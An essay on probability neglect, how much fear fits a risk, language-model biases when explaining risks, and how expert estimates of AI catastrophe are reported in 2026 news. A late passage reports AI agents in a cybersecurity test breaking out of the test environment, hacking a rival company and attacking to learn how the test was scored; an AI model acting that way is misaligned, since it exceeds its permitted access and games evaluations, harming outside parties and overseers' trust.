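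Researchers could fill this gap by making small changes to the experiments by Pachur and his co-workers on drug side effects. Because a model can't experience side effects, they would ask it to advise a patient. The model would first state how much the patient should pay to avoid each side effect, then choose between drugs with different chances of causing them, and finally make the same choices with money in place of the side effects. The probabilities should range from about 0.1% to 99%. If the probability weighting curve were clearly flatter for side effects than for money, the model would show the human pattern.

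Half of the descriptions should be vivid, to test whether gruesome detail flattens the curve further. The researcher should also run the test with and without written reasoning. Tak and colleagues found that models' answers stay closer to expected value when they reason first, so a model that neglects probability when it answers without reasoning might appear to take it into account when it reasons first.

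### When a model explains a risk

A resident of the imaginary town might ask a chatbot how worried she should be about the gas tank. If the ratings of money are any guide, the answer could depend more on the kind of harm than on how large it is, and she would do better to ask about the tank and the road junction in one message. This is an extrapolation, since Marks and Vollberg asked models about their own feelings and not about a user's. It may also matter less for some recent models. Mikaelson and colleagues compared how four of them valued a gamble when the alternatives came in one list or in separate conversations. Three gave the same value either way, while the value that Claude Opus 5 put on the gamble, which was worth 10 tokens on average, shifted by about 1.5. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but its figures measure variation, so they show the reverse.)

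If the chatbot expresses a probability in words, the resident may take them to mean a different number from the one the model would assign. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared the numbers 19 models gave for 11 probability expressions with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, but gave most of them somewhat higher numbers. The largest difference was for "possible", which models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. Even the human average is misleading, because some people take "possible" to mean a chance close to zero and others close to half.

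A chatbot that summarises a report calling a leak "possible" could therefore tell the resident that the chance is about 50%, when the writer meant 1%. The study can't show how models describe very small risks, because the models had to answer in whole percentages, and the tank's 1 in 10,000 risk would round to zero. Petridis and colleagues also cite Belem and co-workers, who found that models give the same expression a higher number when they treat the statement as true. For a disputed subject like AI catastrophe, a model's reading of "likely" might depend partly on whether its training had led it to treat the claim as true.

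Language models may struggle to warn readers when someone else's writing plays on their fears. *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026) tested six leading models on 50 news articles in which trained annotators had marked passages likely to trigger any of nine biases, including the identifiable victim effect and negativity bias (the tendency to give bad news too much weight). The models could often tell which biases an article might trigger, but were poor at finding the passages responsible. On a measure that runs from 0 to 1, the best model scored 0.22, while two human annotators agreed with each other at 0.50.

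The models over-reported negativity bias, finding it in 39 articles on average, while the agreed human labels had it in 23. The human labels are shaky here, as one annotator had marked 24 articles and the other 11. But the models also over-reported two other biases, and Fettach and De Bie found that most of the passages the models marked for these three biases weren't triggers. The marked passages contained the typical surface cue, such as negative wording, far more often than random text did. The models therefore seem to have responded to the wording whether or not it was manipulative. A chatbot that edited its own warnings this way might remove accurate bad news along with the scaremongering.

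A model's advice can also be cautious for reasons unrelated to the hazard. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more averse to risk. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, had six models first rate the danger in a situation, such as a patient's condition or a drone's flight path, and then decide what to do. Most of the models nearly always made the same decision at a given danger rating, but some consistently chose riskier options than others. Two chatbots could therefore agree about the chance of a leak and give the resident opposite advice about moving house. If they state the probability separately from the advice, she can see that they disagree only about what to do.

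Instructions may help, but only somewhat. Bini, Cong and colleagues report that telling models to make rational decisions reduces their biases. Yet when Zheng told models to base their investments on their own latest probability estimates, the pictures still influenced their choices. A developer could instead have the model estimate the probability in a separate conversation that contains only the facts about the hazard, before it reads the user's frightening story. The story then couldn't influence the estimate, but the developer would still have to decide how much fear is appropriate at that probability.

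## What fear must match to fit a risk

How much fear is appropriate at a given probability depends on whether fear should match the severity of the harm, the expected harm, how easily the harm could happen, or the expected harm adjusted for consent and fairness. These standards lead to different conclusions even about the imaginary town's gas tank and road junction. Expected harm is the best of the four standards, but human fear doesn't have enough range to be proportional to it. At most, we can reasonably ask that people's fear of different hazards be in roughly the right order, stay low for trivial ones, and rise and fall with their probability.

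### Wrong shape and wrong size

In 2000, D'Arms and Jacobson distinguished two ways an emotion can fail to fit its object. Fear has the wrong shape if its object isn't dangerous, like a harmless insect. It has the wrong size if the object is dangerous but the fear is too strong or too weak. Most public arguments about hazards concern size, because nearly every technology could hurt someone.

In *Fitting Anxiety and Prudent Anxiety*, the philosopher James Fritz imagines learning of a significant chance of massive ecological disaster and feeling only the twinge he gets when his niece is about to stub her toe. If the twinge is too weak, he argues, then feeling nothing must be unfitting too, so fit can require an emotion, not just permit it. But countless bad things might happen, and worrying about all of them as much as is fitting would make almost anyone miserable. Limiting the requirement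 to dangers a person notices, or to those bad and likely enough to pass some threshold, wouldn't help much, since a single evening's news covers many such dangers. Fritz concludes that fitting anxiety and prudent anxiety conflict almost all the time. So even if a hazard merits more fear than people feel, they may be better off without the extra fear.

The size of a fear depends on more than how it feels. Mason, in *Dimensions of Emotional Fit*, describes a man, Tony, whose fear accurately presents something as mildly dangerous but takes up all his attention and gives him a very strong urge to escape. Tony's fear seems too big, even though he isn't wrong about the danger. Mason counts attention and motivation as part of an emotion's strength and leaves open whether bodily feelings, such as a pounding heart, also count. Mason also allows that a range of strengths may fit the same object, so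 two residents could fear the tank to somewhat different degrees without either being wrong.

### The tank and the junction under four standards

Each year, the tank still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 1,000 people, and the junction has a 1 in 10 chance of killing one. Suppose the tank would leak only if three separate safety systems failed on the same day, while one driver glancing at a phone would be enough to cause a crash. The company installed the tank without asking anyone, but people choose to drive through the junction. The last standard in the table requires a number, so suppose a death counts three times as much when people neither agreed to the risk nor benefit from it.

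| What fear should match | Tank | Junction | Which merits more fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity alone | 1,000 deaths | 1 death | The tank, by far |
| Expected harm | 0.1 deaths a year | 0.1 deaths a year | Neither |
| How easily it could happen | Three failures on one day | One careless glance | The junction |
| Expected harm, adjusted for consent and fairness | 0.3 | 0.1 | The tank, by less |

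One of Fritz's examples shows that a very small probability can be enough for anxiety to have the right shape. Someone has entered you in a lottery against your will. Your name is on one of 1,000 slips of paper, and if it is drawn, you lose your most prized possessions and spend three months in solitary confinement. Some anxiety seems fitting, even if there are 100,000 slips. But probability still matters to the size of the anxiety. If only severity mattered, you would have no reason to feel relieved on learning that there were 100,000 slips and not two. D'Arms and Jacobson also treat probability as relevant. In their 2023 book, which Mason quotes, they call a thing dangerous when it is "sufficiently likely and sufficiently bad" to merit one's full attention, but this doesn't settle how much fear a given danger merits.

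Expected harm explains why falling odds should bring relief and why a worse outcome should be more frightening. It is also the standard meaning of "risk" in professional risk analysis, according to *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*. *Varieties of Risk* cites evidence that this definition is technical and may not connect directly with ordinary judgments of risk. Expected harm may still be the right standard for fear, but analysts' use of it isn't enough to show that.

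Expected harm is highest when the harm is certain, but fear may no longer be the right emotion then. Blatter (2024), in *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear*, suggests that sadness fits a loss that has already happened, and that dread, terror or despair may fit one that is sure to come. Expected harm can still determine how much fear fits wherever fear is the right emotion, so this isn't a serious problem. Timing is harder to explain. Suppose you learn at eight in the morning that a relative will have a dangerous operation, and that you won't hear the result until just after midnight. Fritz thinks more anxiety fits at midnight than at noon, although neither the odds nor the stakes have changed. If he is right, neither expected harm nor any of the other three candidates, as they stand, can fully explain how much fear fits.

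### Bombs that could easily explode

The third candidate comes from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, who holds that risk depends on how much the world would have to change for the harm to happen. Philosophers call this the modal account because it concerns possibility rather than probability. Pritchard imagines two hidden bombs, each with a 1 in 14 million chance of exploding. The first explodes if certain numbers come up in the national lottery. The second explodes only if the weakest horse wins the Grand National by at least ten furlongs, the worst team left in the FA Cup beats the best by at least ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously says a sentence in Polish during her next speech. The first bomb seems riskier, since only a few lottery balls would have to fall differently.

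Ware, in *Emotions in the Evaluation of Legal Risk*, applies this account to emotion. She points out that people are poor at reasoning about probabilities but good at imagining how things might have gone differently. If risk depends on how easily something could happen, emotions might be better guides to it than critics suppose. She offers this as speculation, and her own example, the anger of jurors who see gruesome photographs, shows how emotion could also mislead people about how easily something could happen. An angry juror can easily imagine the killer going free, and so may underrate the risk of convicting an innocent person.

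Even if people feel that the first bomb is riskier, they probably should not fear it more. We would expect one explosion among 14 million towns with the first kind of bomb, the same number as among 14 million towns with the second, so someone choosing where to live would be no safer in one group than in the other. The first bomb may feel riskier because people doubt that the second chain of events is as likely as it is in the example.

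The problem gets worse if the first bomb explodes on any of 1,000 sets of lottery numbers instead of one. The chance of an explosion is now 1 in 14,000, but it would still take only a few balls falling differently to set the bomb off, so its modal risk has hardly changed. Fear that matched modal risk would barely respond to this thousandfold increase in probability, so a form of probability neglect would count as fitting.

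The account also can't compare the tank with the junction on its own. *Three conceptions of risk* explains that Pritchard wants to replace only the probability part of the usual analysis, so severity must still be weighed separately. But the account doesn't specify how many extra deaths would offset the need for two more safety systems to fail. The table ranks the junction as the greater risk only because that row ignores severity.

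Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020), in *Varieties of Risk*, also conclude that the modal account is unsuited to the roles a notion of risk has to play. They explore combining probability with normalcy, which depends roughly on how much special explanation an event would need. A set of lottery numbers coming up would need none, but a royal suddenly speaking Polish would. This may explain why the first bomb seems riskier than the second, but it doesn't give anyone near the first more reason to move away.

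### Which parts of dread are fear

The fourth candidate is the most controversial because it treats consent and fairness as reasons for greater fear. Sunstein calls probability neglect "quasi-rationality", meaning less than full rationality. He thinks experts reason more clearly than the public on this point because they focus on the number of lives at stake, which forces them to consider probability.

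Slovic argued in 1987 that laypeople's idea of risk is richer than experts' and reflects legitimate concerns that expert assessments leave out. According to Ware, the philosopher Sabine Roeser argues that emotions help people judge the moral side of technological risks, through imagination, sympathy and empathy. The legal scholar Dan Kahan similarly argued in 2008 that emotions help people see what accepting a risk would mean in light of their cultural values. But Slovic also thinks that the affect heuristic can mislead people, and Roeser criticises him for giving emotion too small a role.

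The disagreement with Sunstein is narrower than it looks, because he concedes in a footnote that ordinary people sometimes care, rationally, about values that experts disregard. He objects to probability neglect, and an appeal to consent doesn't answer that objection. In the experiments on drug side effects, probability affected choices about side effects less than it affected choices about money, although consent and fairness were the same in both. Besides, imposing a 1 in 100 chance of death on people without asking them is worse than imposing a 1 in 10,000 chance, so even a feeling about lack of consent should respond to probability.

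Slovic, Roeser and Kahan have a stronger case about why people are more upset by one hazard than by another with the same expected harm. A death count doesn't include everything that matters about the tank. Kahan's version, though, makes it hard to say when anyone's fear is mistaken. If people's cultural values determine how much fear a hazard merits, one group could be terrified of the tank and another indifferent to it, and both could be right.

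Even if a strong feeling about the tank registers something important, that feeling need not be fear. Mason distinguishes emotions partly by their goals. Fear motivates people to get safe, while indignation motivates them to make offenders hold themselves accountable and make amends. If the company fits a better valve but never apologises for hiding the tank, residents have less to fear but just as much to be indignant about. If it apologises and pays compensation but leaves the old valve in place, they have less to be indignant about but are in as much danger as before.

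Applying this test to the features that make people dread a hazard, and to unfairness, gives a rough division.

| Feature of the hazard | Reason for more fear? | Reason for indignation? |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to kill | Yes, because it makes the harm worse | Only if someone is to blame |
| Kills many at once | Yes, if this is worse than the same number of separate deaths | Only if someone is to blame |
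| Uncontrollable | Yes, if people are less able to protect themselves | If someone took control away from them |
| Involuntary | Only if people can't get away | Yes, if someone imposed it without asking |
| Unfair | No | Yes |

The row on control is the least certain. *Fear beyond danger* argues that fear is properly a response to what is unsafe, which depends on both how threatening a thing is and how well the person can handle it. A snake is less frightening to someone who knows how to catch it. But that person is also less likely to be bitten, so expected harm already reflects some of the difference. A car passenger is a better test because she and the driver face the same crash. If she is more afraid only because someone else is steering, her extra fear is a mistake if fear should match expected harm, but it may not be one on the view in *Fear beyond danger*.

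It can be hard to separate fear of terrorism from anger about it. Eran Fish argues that the fear can be reasonable even though road accidents kill far more people. He thinks that focusing on risk per capita is misleading and that terrorism isn't mainly about risk. People are upset partly because someone means to kill them. That is a reason for anger, but it can also be a reason for fear, because past death tolls are a poor guide to future ones when an enemy intends to strike again.

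Residents therefore seem to have more reason to be upset about the tank than about the junction, but not all of those reasons seem to be reasons for fear, as the fourth candidate counts them. Expected harm remains the best of the four candidates. Anyone who thinks a thousand deaths at once are worse than a thousand separate ones can still count the leak as a more severe harm.

### Fear has a ceiling

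Suppose the faintest fear a person can notice is 1 and the most intense terror a person can feel is 100. If a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying this year merits a fear of 1, proportional fear reaches 100 at a chance of 1 in 1,000. Many healthy forty-year-olds in rich countries face roughly that chance from all causes, so they would have to live in terror. A patient with a 1 in 10 chance of dying in an operation would need a fear of 10,000. If instead the death of everyone on Earth merits 100, a leak that kills 1,000 people merits about a hundred-thousandth of a point, which is too faint to notice.

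Mason's broader idea of strength helps only a little. Attention also has a ceiling, since nobody can give a danger more than their full attention. Fear of a worse danger can last longer. A person might think about one hazard for an hour a year and another for most of every day, but this adds only a few powers of ten.

Fear could instead increase by the same amount each time the expected harm becomes ten times as large. There are about 16 such steps between a one in a million chance of a single death and the certain death of eight billion people, so each step would add roughly six points on the 100-point scale. These numbers are only an illustration, but any scale that covers such a range must compress it somehow.

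Slovic seems right to criticise people for valuing lives less as the number of deaths grows. But if only their feelings level off, they aren't necessarily making a mistake, because feelings can't keep getting stronger indefinitely. Fear is the wrong size when it stops rising long before it reaches its maximum, or when people treat its intensity as a direct measure of how much a hazard matters. Budgets can vary far more than fear can, so a government can spend a hundred times as much on one hazard as on another, even though no official can be a hundred times as afraid of it.

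If proportional fear is impossible, we could make two weaker demands, that people fear more harmful hazards more than less harmful ones and that their fear of a given hazard change when its probability changes. Meeting both is still not enough, as the example of three imaginary residents shows.

| Resident's fear (0–100) | Tank at a 1 in 100 chance | Tank at a 1 in 10,000 chance | A wasp |
|---|---|---|---|
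| First | 80 | 80 | 10 |
| Second | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Third | 98 | 97 | 96 |

The first resident is right to fear the tank more than a wasp, but his fear doesn't change with the probability of a leak. The second responds to probability but fears wasps more than the tank. A ranking that treated the tank at each probability as a separate hazard would reveal the first resident's mistake too. The third ranks the hazards correctly and responds to probability, but is terrified of everything. A reasonable standard must therefore also require that trivial risks arouse little or no fear.

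The demand about probability is the easiest of these to defend and test, because people can accept it without agreeing on how a thousand deaths at once compare with a thousand separate ones, or on how much consent matters. Of the four candidates, only severity alone and ease of occurrence allow fear to stay the same when the probability changes greatly, which is a good reason to reject both. However, the demand sets no minimum for how much fear should change. On the scale above, a hundredfold drop in probability lowers fitting fear by only about 12 points, and a small experiment could easily miss a change that small.

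### When nobody knows the probability

Blatter concludes that whether fear of a harm is warranted depends on how confident a person's evidence entitles them to be that it has happened or will happen, rather than on its objective chance. He describes an investor whose phone dies just after his broker tells him that the stock market has crashed. The investor's money is already either gone or safe, so there is no objective chance left to fear, but his fear is clearly reasonable. By this standard, someone can reasonably fear an event that has no track record if their evidence supports some real confidence that it will happen.

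When the evidence is too thin to support a particular probability, Sunstein allows a focus on the worst outcome, a rule called maximin. Applied to fear rather than policy, this rule would make fear depend only on severity, so anything that could conceivably end in disaster would call for extreme fear. Even without a particular number, people can usually rule out some probabilities. The residents might not know how reliable the tank's valve is, but if similar valves have worked for decades, they can be confident that it won't fail this week.

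Anxiety may fit such cases better than fear. Fritz argues that anxiety fits any bad outcome that a person's evidence leaves unsettled. The philosopher Charlie Kurth, whose work Fritz discusses, calls the object of anxiety "problematic uncertainty". Anxious people tend to gather information, reflect and act cautiously, which helps when a danger is unclear, whereas fear motivates people to get away. Kurth adds that anxiety fits only when a person has reason to investigate the threat and reduce their exposure to it. Fritz doubts this, because anxiety also seems fitting in someone who can only wait for the result of a relative's operation.

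Writers can seem to agree about anxiety while using the word in different senses. Fritz uses it broadly enough to include worry about a lottery with exact odds, so in his sense it isn't especially suited to unknown probabilities. In the narrower sense, it fits best when people don't know whether there is a danger at all. If the tank held a new, untested chemical, the residents should first find out whether it was poisonous. If it held a gas that everyone knew to be deadly, behind a valve of uncertain reliability, fear would fit as well. For a catastrophe caused by AI, people disagree about both whether the danger exists and how probable it is. Anxiety seems to fit better when someone's evidence leaves open whether the danger exists, and fear when the evidence supports a serious chance of catastrophe.

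Calling the emotion anxiety leaves open how strong it should be, since anxiety can also be too weak or too strong. When the probability is uncertain within limits, a range of strengths is defensible, though it may be narrower than one would expect. Suppose the residents know only that the yearly chance of a leak lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. The expected harm then ranges from 0.01 to 1 death a year, a hundredfold difference that could decide whether a new safety system is worth buying. On the compressed scale, the same uncertainty changes how afraid they should be by only about 12 points out of 100. They could therefore have a fairly good idea of how much fear fits the risk but very little idea how much money the town should spend.

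## A standard for communicating AI risk

People need some idea of how probable an AI catastrophe is to judge how much they should fear it. Experts' median estimates range from 0.1% to 10%, depending on who answers, what counts as a catastrophe and the time frame. Communicators can't settle that disagreement, but they can report it. They can also check whether a message would produce the same level of fear whatever the probability, as several well-known warnings and reassurances from 2026 would.

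### What the experts estimate

The most quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a median answer of 5% in the 2023 survey. The results of the latest survey, held in December 2024, came out only in September 2026. The median had risen to 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

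Only about a tenth of the invited researchers replied, and the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. That could raise or lower the estimates, since someone who expects very powerful AI may also expect it to be very dangerous.

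The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports answers to a different question, how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. A panel of AI experts answered it in May and June 2026, as did superforecasters, who have exceptional records in predicting events. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, gives their medians. The institute also put a similar question to four leading language models, as *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains.

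| Who answered | Outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | No deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment | – | – | – | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or disempowerment | – | – | – | 10% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Over 10% of people die | 0.3% | 2% | 5% | – |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | Over 10% of people die | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% | – |
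| Four language models, 2026 | At least 10% of people die | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% | – |

Some of the differences arise because the questions cover different outcomes. A world in which AI systems rule over billions of living people would count under AI Impacts' question but not under the institute's. A man-made plague that killed a fifth of humanity might count only under the institute's. Someone could therefore answer 10% to one question and 5% to the other without contradicting themselves.

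The medians also don't show how widely the experts disagree. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of answers to the 2023 question ran from 0% to 70%. In the 2024 survey, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Individual experts are also unsure of their own numbers. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, analysed all the panel's forecasts and found that about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and about half from uncertainty within each expert's own forecasts.

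The median expert on the panel gives a catastrophe by 2100 a 2% chance if AI progress until 2030 is slow and a 10% chance if it is rapid. The institute describes this as roughly a fivefold increase, while Bloomberg reports that rapid progress about doubled the odds. Both are right, because 10% is five times the 2% for slow progress and twice the 5% that experts give without assuming a speed.

"Catastrophe" can also mean something much smaller. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a summary of the survey of 272 experts mentioned earlier, reports that they judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030. Financial losses above $100 billion were enough to count as catastrophic. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* opens with the danger of "an international catastrophe within five years", which many readers will take to mean something worse,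 and gives the definition only later.

Some of the highest estimates come from people who have worked at AI companies. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists three estimates of the probability of human extinction. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts it above 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts it at about 50% with no stated deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or slows it down.

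The non-profit Palisade Research interviewed Irving and 11 other current and former AI laboratory employees on film. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that it found them through its own contacts and that those who agreed mostly had something to say. In another study, only 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern, Portfolio reports. This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts results, because a researcher can think extinction 10% likely and still worry more about misinformation.

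Someone who asks a chatbot will get little sense of this disagreement. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. He thinks the answers probably reflect human writing, including published surveys, and warns that they may convey a consensus that doesn't exist. The answers also agree less than they appear to. More expensive models tended to give higher ones. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its four models about a catastrophe by 2050, Claude Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%.

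### One person's risk in one year

A percentage over a century is hard to compare with everyday dangers, so it helps to convert it into a yearly risk. Suppose extinction has a 5% chance over the next century, and that the chance, q, is the same every year. Humanity then survives all hundred years with probability (1 − q)^100:

(1 − q)^100 = 0.95, so q ≈ 0.00051, or about 1 in 1,950

Since extinction would kill everyone, its yearly probability is also each person's yearly risk of dying from it. For comparison, road crashes kill roughly 40,000 Americans a year, or about 1 in 8,500 people.

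| Estimate | Average person's yearly risk of death | Compared with American roads |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of extinction within ten years | 1 in 95 | About 90 times as high |
| 5% chance of extinction over a century | 1 in 1,950 | Over 4 times as high |
| 5% chance by 2100 that 10% of people die | 1 in 14,500 | A little over half |
| 0.1% chance of extinction over a century | 1 in 100,000 | About a twelfth |

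An American who accepts the 5% estimate for extinction should think AI is more than four times as likely as a road crash to kill her in a given year. If she accepts the 0.1% estimate, she should think a crash is about twelve times as likely as AI to kill her. The appropriate level of fear therefore depends heavily on which estimate is right. But on the compressed scale from the previous section, this fiftyfold difference in risk corresponds to a difference in fear of only about ten points out of 100.

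The third row shows why the outcome matters as much as the percentage. The expert panel's 5% is for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. If it happened, each person's chance of dying would be more than one in ten, and would rise with the number of deaths.

A constant yearly chance is a simplification, but the panel's medians roughly fit it. They imply that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is about 1 in 1,500 until 2030, 1 in 1,200 from then until 2050, and 1 in 1,600 for the rest of the century. The four language models gave a much less even forecast, with a 0.01% chance in the next 12 months and a 0.47% chance by the end of 2030. Spreading the 0.47% evenly over that period would make the first year's chance more than ten times the models' own estimate.

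### Five rules

The evidence in earlier sections suggests five rules that a writer, an editor or the developer of a chatbot could check.

1. Beside any vivid scenario, give its probability, the exact outcome, the deadline, any conditions and the source.
2. Show how far informed people disagree.
3. Compare risks using the same outcome, the same period and the same denominator.
4. Ask whether the message would be just as frightening if the probability were a hundred times lower.
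5. For a reassuring message, ask whether it would be just as calming if the probability were a hundred times higher.

A vivid scenario needs a number because the word "could" doesn't give one. "AI could kill everyone" is true whether the chance is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 million, so readers have to guess the probability or ignore it. Metaphors can suggest a number by accident. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called the current path "playing Russian roulette with humanity", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Russian roulette with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver carries a 1 in 6 chance of death, which may not be the probability he meant.

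The least disputed requirement for fitting fear is that it should change when the probability does. A writer can check this by lowering the probability in a message a hundredfold and rereading it to see whether it is less frightening. A message that gives no probability fails the test.

A better check is to give the two versions to different readers and ask them to rate their fear from 0 to 100. If the expected drop in fear is about 12 points, as on the compressed scale, and readers' answers typically differ from the average by about 25 points, about 70 readers per version would give the writer a good chance of detecting it. A message with an invented number could also pass this test, so the number's source matters too.

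### The rules applied to real messages

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, backed him in a post quoted in *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026): "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". For such a short message, this communicates the risk well, because it gives the outcome, a number and a deadline, and makes clear that the estimate is his own. It would be much less alarming if the figure were 0.1% instead of 10%. Its main fault is omitting how many experts would give a far lower figure.

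News versions of the warning were worse than the original. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reports that Hubinger thought current risks were low and that his estimate assumed a lack of proper safeguards. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) omits both qualifications and the deadline. The summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changes "within the next decade" to "this decade", although the article gives the deadline correctly.

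The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) moves the deadline to the 2030 football World Cup and attributes the forecast to a whistleblower. It apparently combines Hubinger's number with Coxon's date. A 10% chance over ten years is about 1 in 95 a year, but a 10% chance by summer 2030 is about 1 in 36 a year. The summary of Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, includes only the claim that AI could exterminate humanity "within the decade", wording that fits any probability.

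Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later warned that a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet" within a year, according to The Irish Times. The deadline is useful because people can check the forecast when the year is up. But the warning as reported includes no probability, and a system capable of something won't necessarily do it. At an Axios event in September 2025, Amodei did give a number, putting the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. The Forecasting Research Institute now presents this as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, which is a more specific and more frightening claim.

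Reassuring claims can also leave out the size of a risk. The Bloomberg article mentions OpenAI's claim that its latest model is safer than earlier ones. That would be true if the chance of a serious accident had fallen from 10% to 9%, or from 0.01% to 0.001%. A reader can't tell which, so the claim would be just as reassuring if the danger were a hundred times greater. An analyst quoted in the article says the new model may also be less transparent, which would make the claim harder for outsiders to check.

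The philosopher Carissa Véliz offers a more careful kind of reassurance in The Irish Times. She says that forecasts are "all over the place because we are clueless" and concludes that we can learn little about the world from them. The article compares a 2023 estimate of 30.5% for a catastrophe that kills most people by 2200 with an estimate of 2.1% for one that kills at least a tenth of them by 2100. The different deadlines explain only a little of that gap, since at the same yearly rate 2.1% by 2100 becomes about 5% by 2200, so the disagreement is real, as Véliz says. But being clueless is no reason for calm, because the probability could then be high as well as low. Her better reason is that she has more trust in the superforecasters, who gave the lower estimate.

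A news report about a past incident should tell readers what the incident makes more likely, even though the incident itself needs no probability. To explain how AI might destroy humanity, the Los Angeles Times writes that a "swarm of 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into a rival company". According to SMARTmania, this happened during a cybersecurity test, and the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. The incident shows that agents can break out of a test environment and cooperate in an attack, but it is much weaker evidence about extinction.

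A smaller disaster would be a more relevant comparison. The median expert on the institute's panel gives a 62% chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. It would also help to know how many similar tests had ended without a break-in.

The Bloomberg article itself comes closest to following the rules. It asks whether AI will kill us all, answers that nobody knows but probably not, and gives estimates from both experts and superforecasters, with their deadlines. But those estimates are for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, not everyone.

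A message that follows the rules can still be short and alarming:

*AI could cause a catastrophe that kills more than 800 million people. In 2026, the median expert on one forecasting panel put the chance of this by 2100 at 5%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 2%. Individual experts disagree widely, and nobody can calculate the chance from past cases.*

### Objections to the rules

The rules allow vivid descriptions and comparisons, which can help campaigners who worry that numbers will dull a fear people ought to feel. A bare "5%" probably arouses little emotion, but a campaigner can describe the catastrophe in detail and add that a 5% chance of extinction over a century would be more than four times an American's risk of dying on the roads. If the audience's fear disappears when they learn the probability, they may have been imagining a much larger one. A 0.1% chance is harder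 to convey because it sounds negligible. Writing it as 1 in 1,000 would help, as would explaining why even that is too high.

A more serious objection is that the numbers are not good enough to publish. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay that its authors reposted in 2026, argues that no validated method produces them. People tend to trust a number more than a word, so a guess can look like a measurement. The essay recommends asking for evidence for forecasts of AI catastrophe, as we would if someone announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years. It doesn't oppose forecasting in general, and one of its authors advises the institute's expert panel.

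This is a strong argument against giving numbers without a source, a range or a reason, and a good reason to round 0.88% to 1%. The AI Impacts results show how much the wording of a question can matter. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about machines being able to automate every occupation, they gave the same chance only by 2098.

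Describing the risk in words doesn't avoid the problem, though. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control, a phrase that could mean 2% or 40%. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* cites a Cybernews survey of 103 researchers, 30.4% of whom found it "very plausible" that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, which is also vague. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop modern AI, set a better example when he told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

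Admitting so much uncertainty might reduce trust in a communicator. In 2020, Van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, using facts such as unemployment figures. Adding a numerical range reduced trust only slightly, while a vague statement that the figure was uncertain reduced it more. But the ranges were narrow, and nobody was disputing the figures. A 2020 review by Gustafson and Rice found that disagreement among experts was more likely than numerical ranges to have bad effects on audiences. Since the uncertainty about AI is largely disagreement among experts, showing it may well reduce trust. Hiding it could do more damage once the audience hears from an expert who disagrees.

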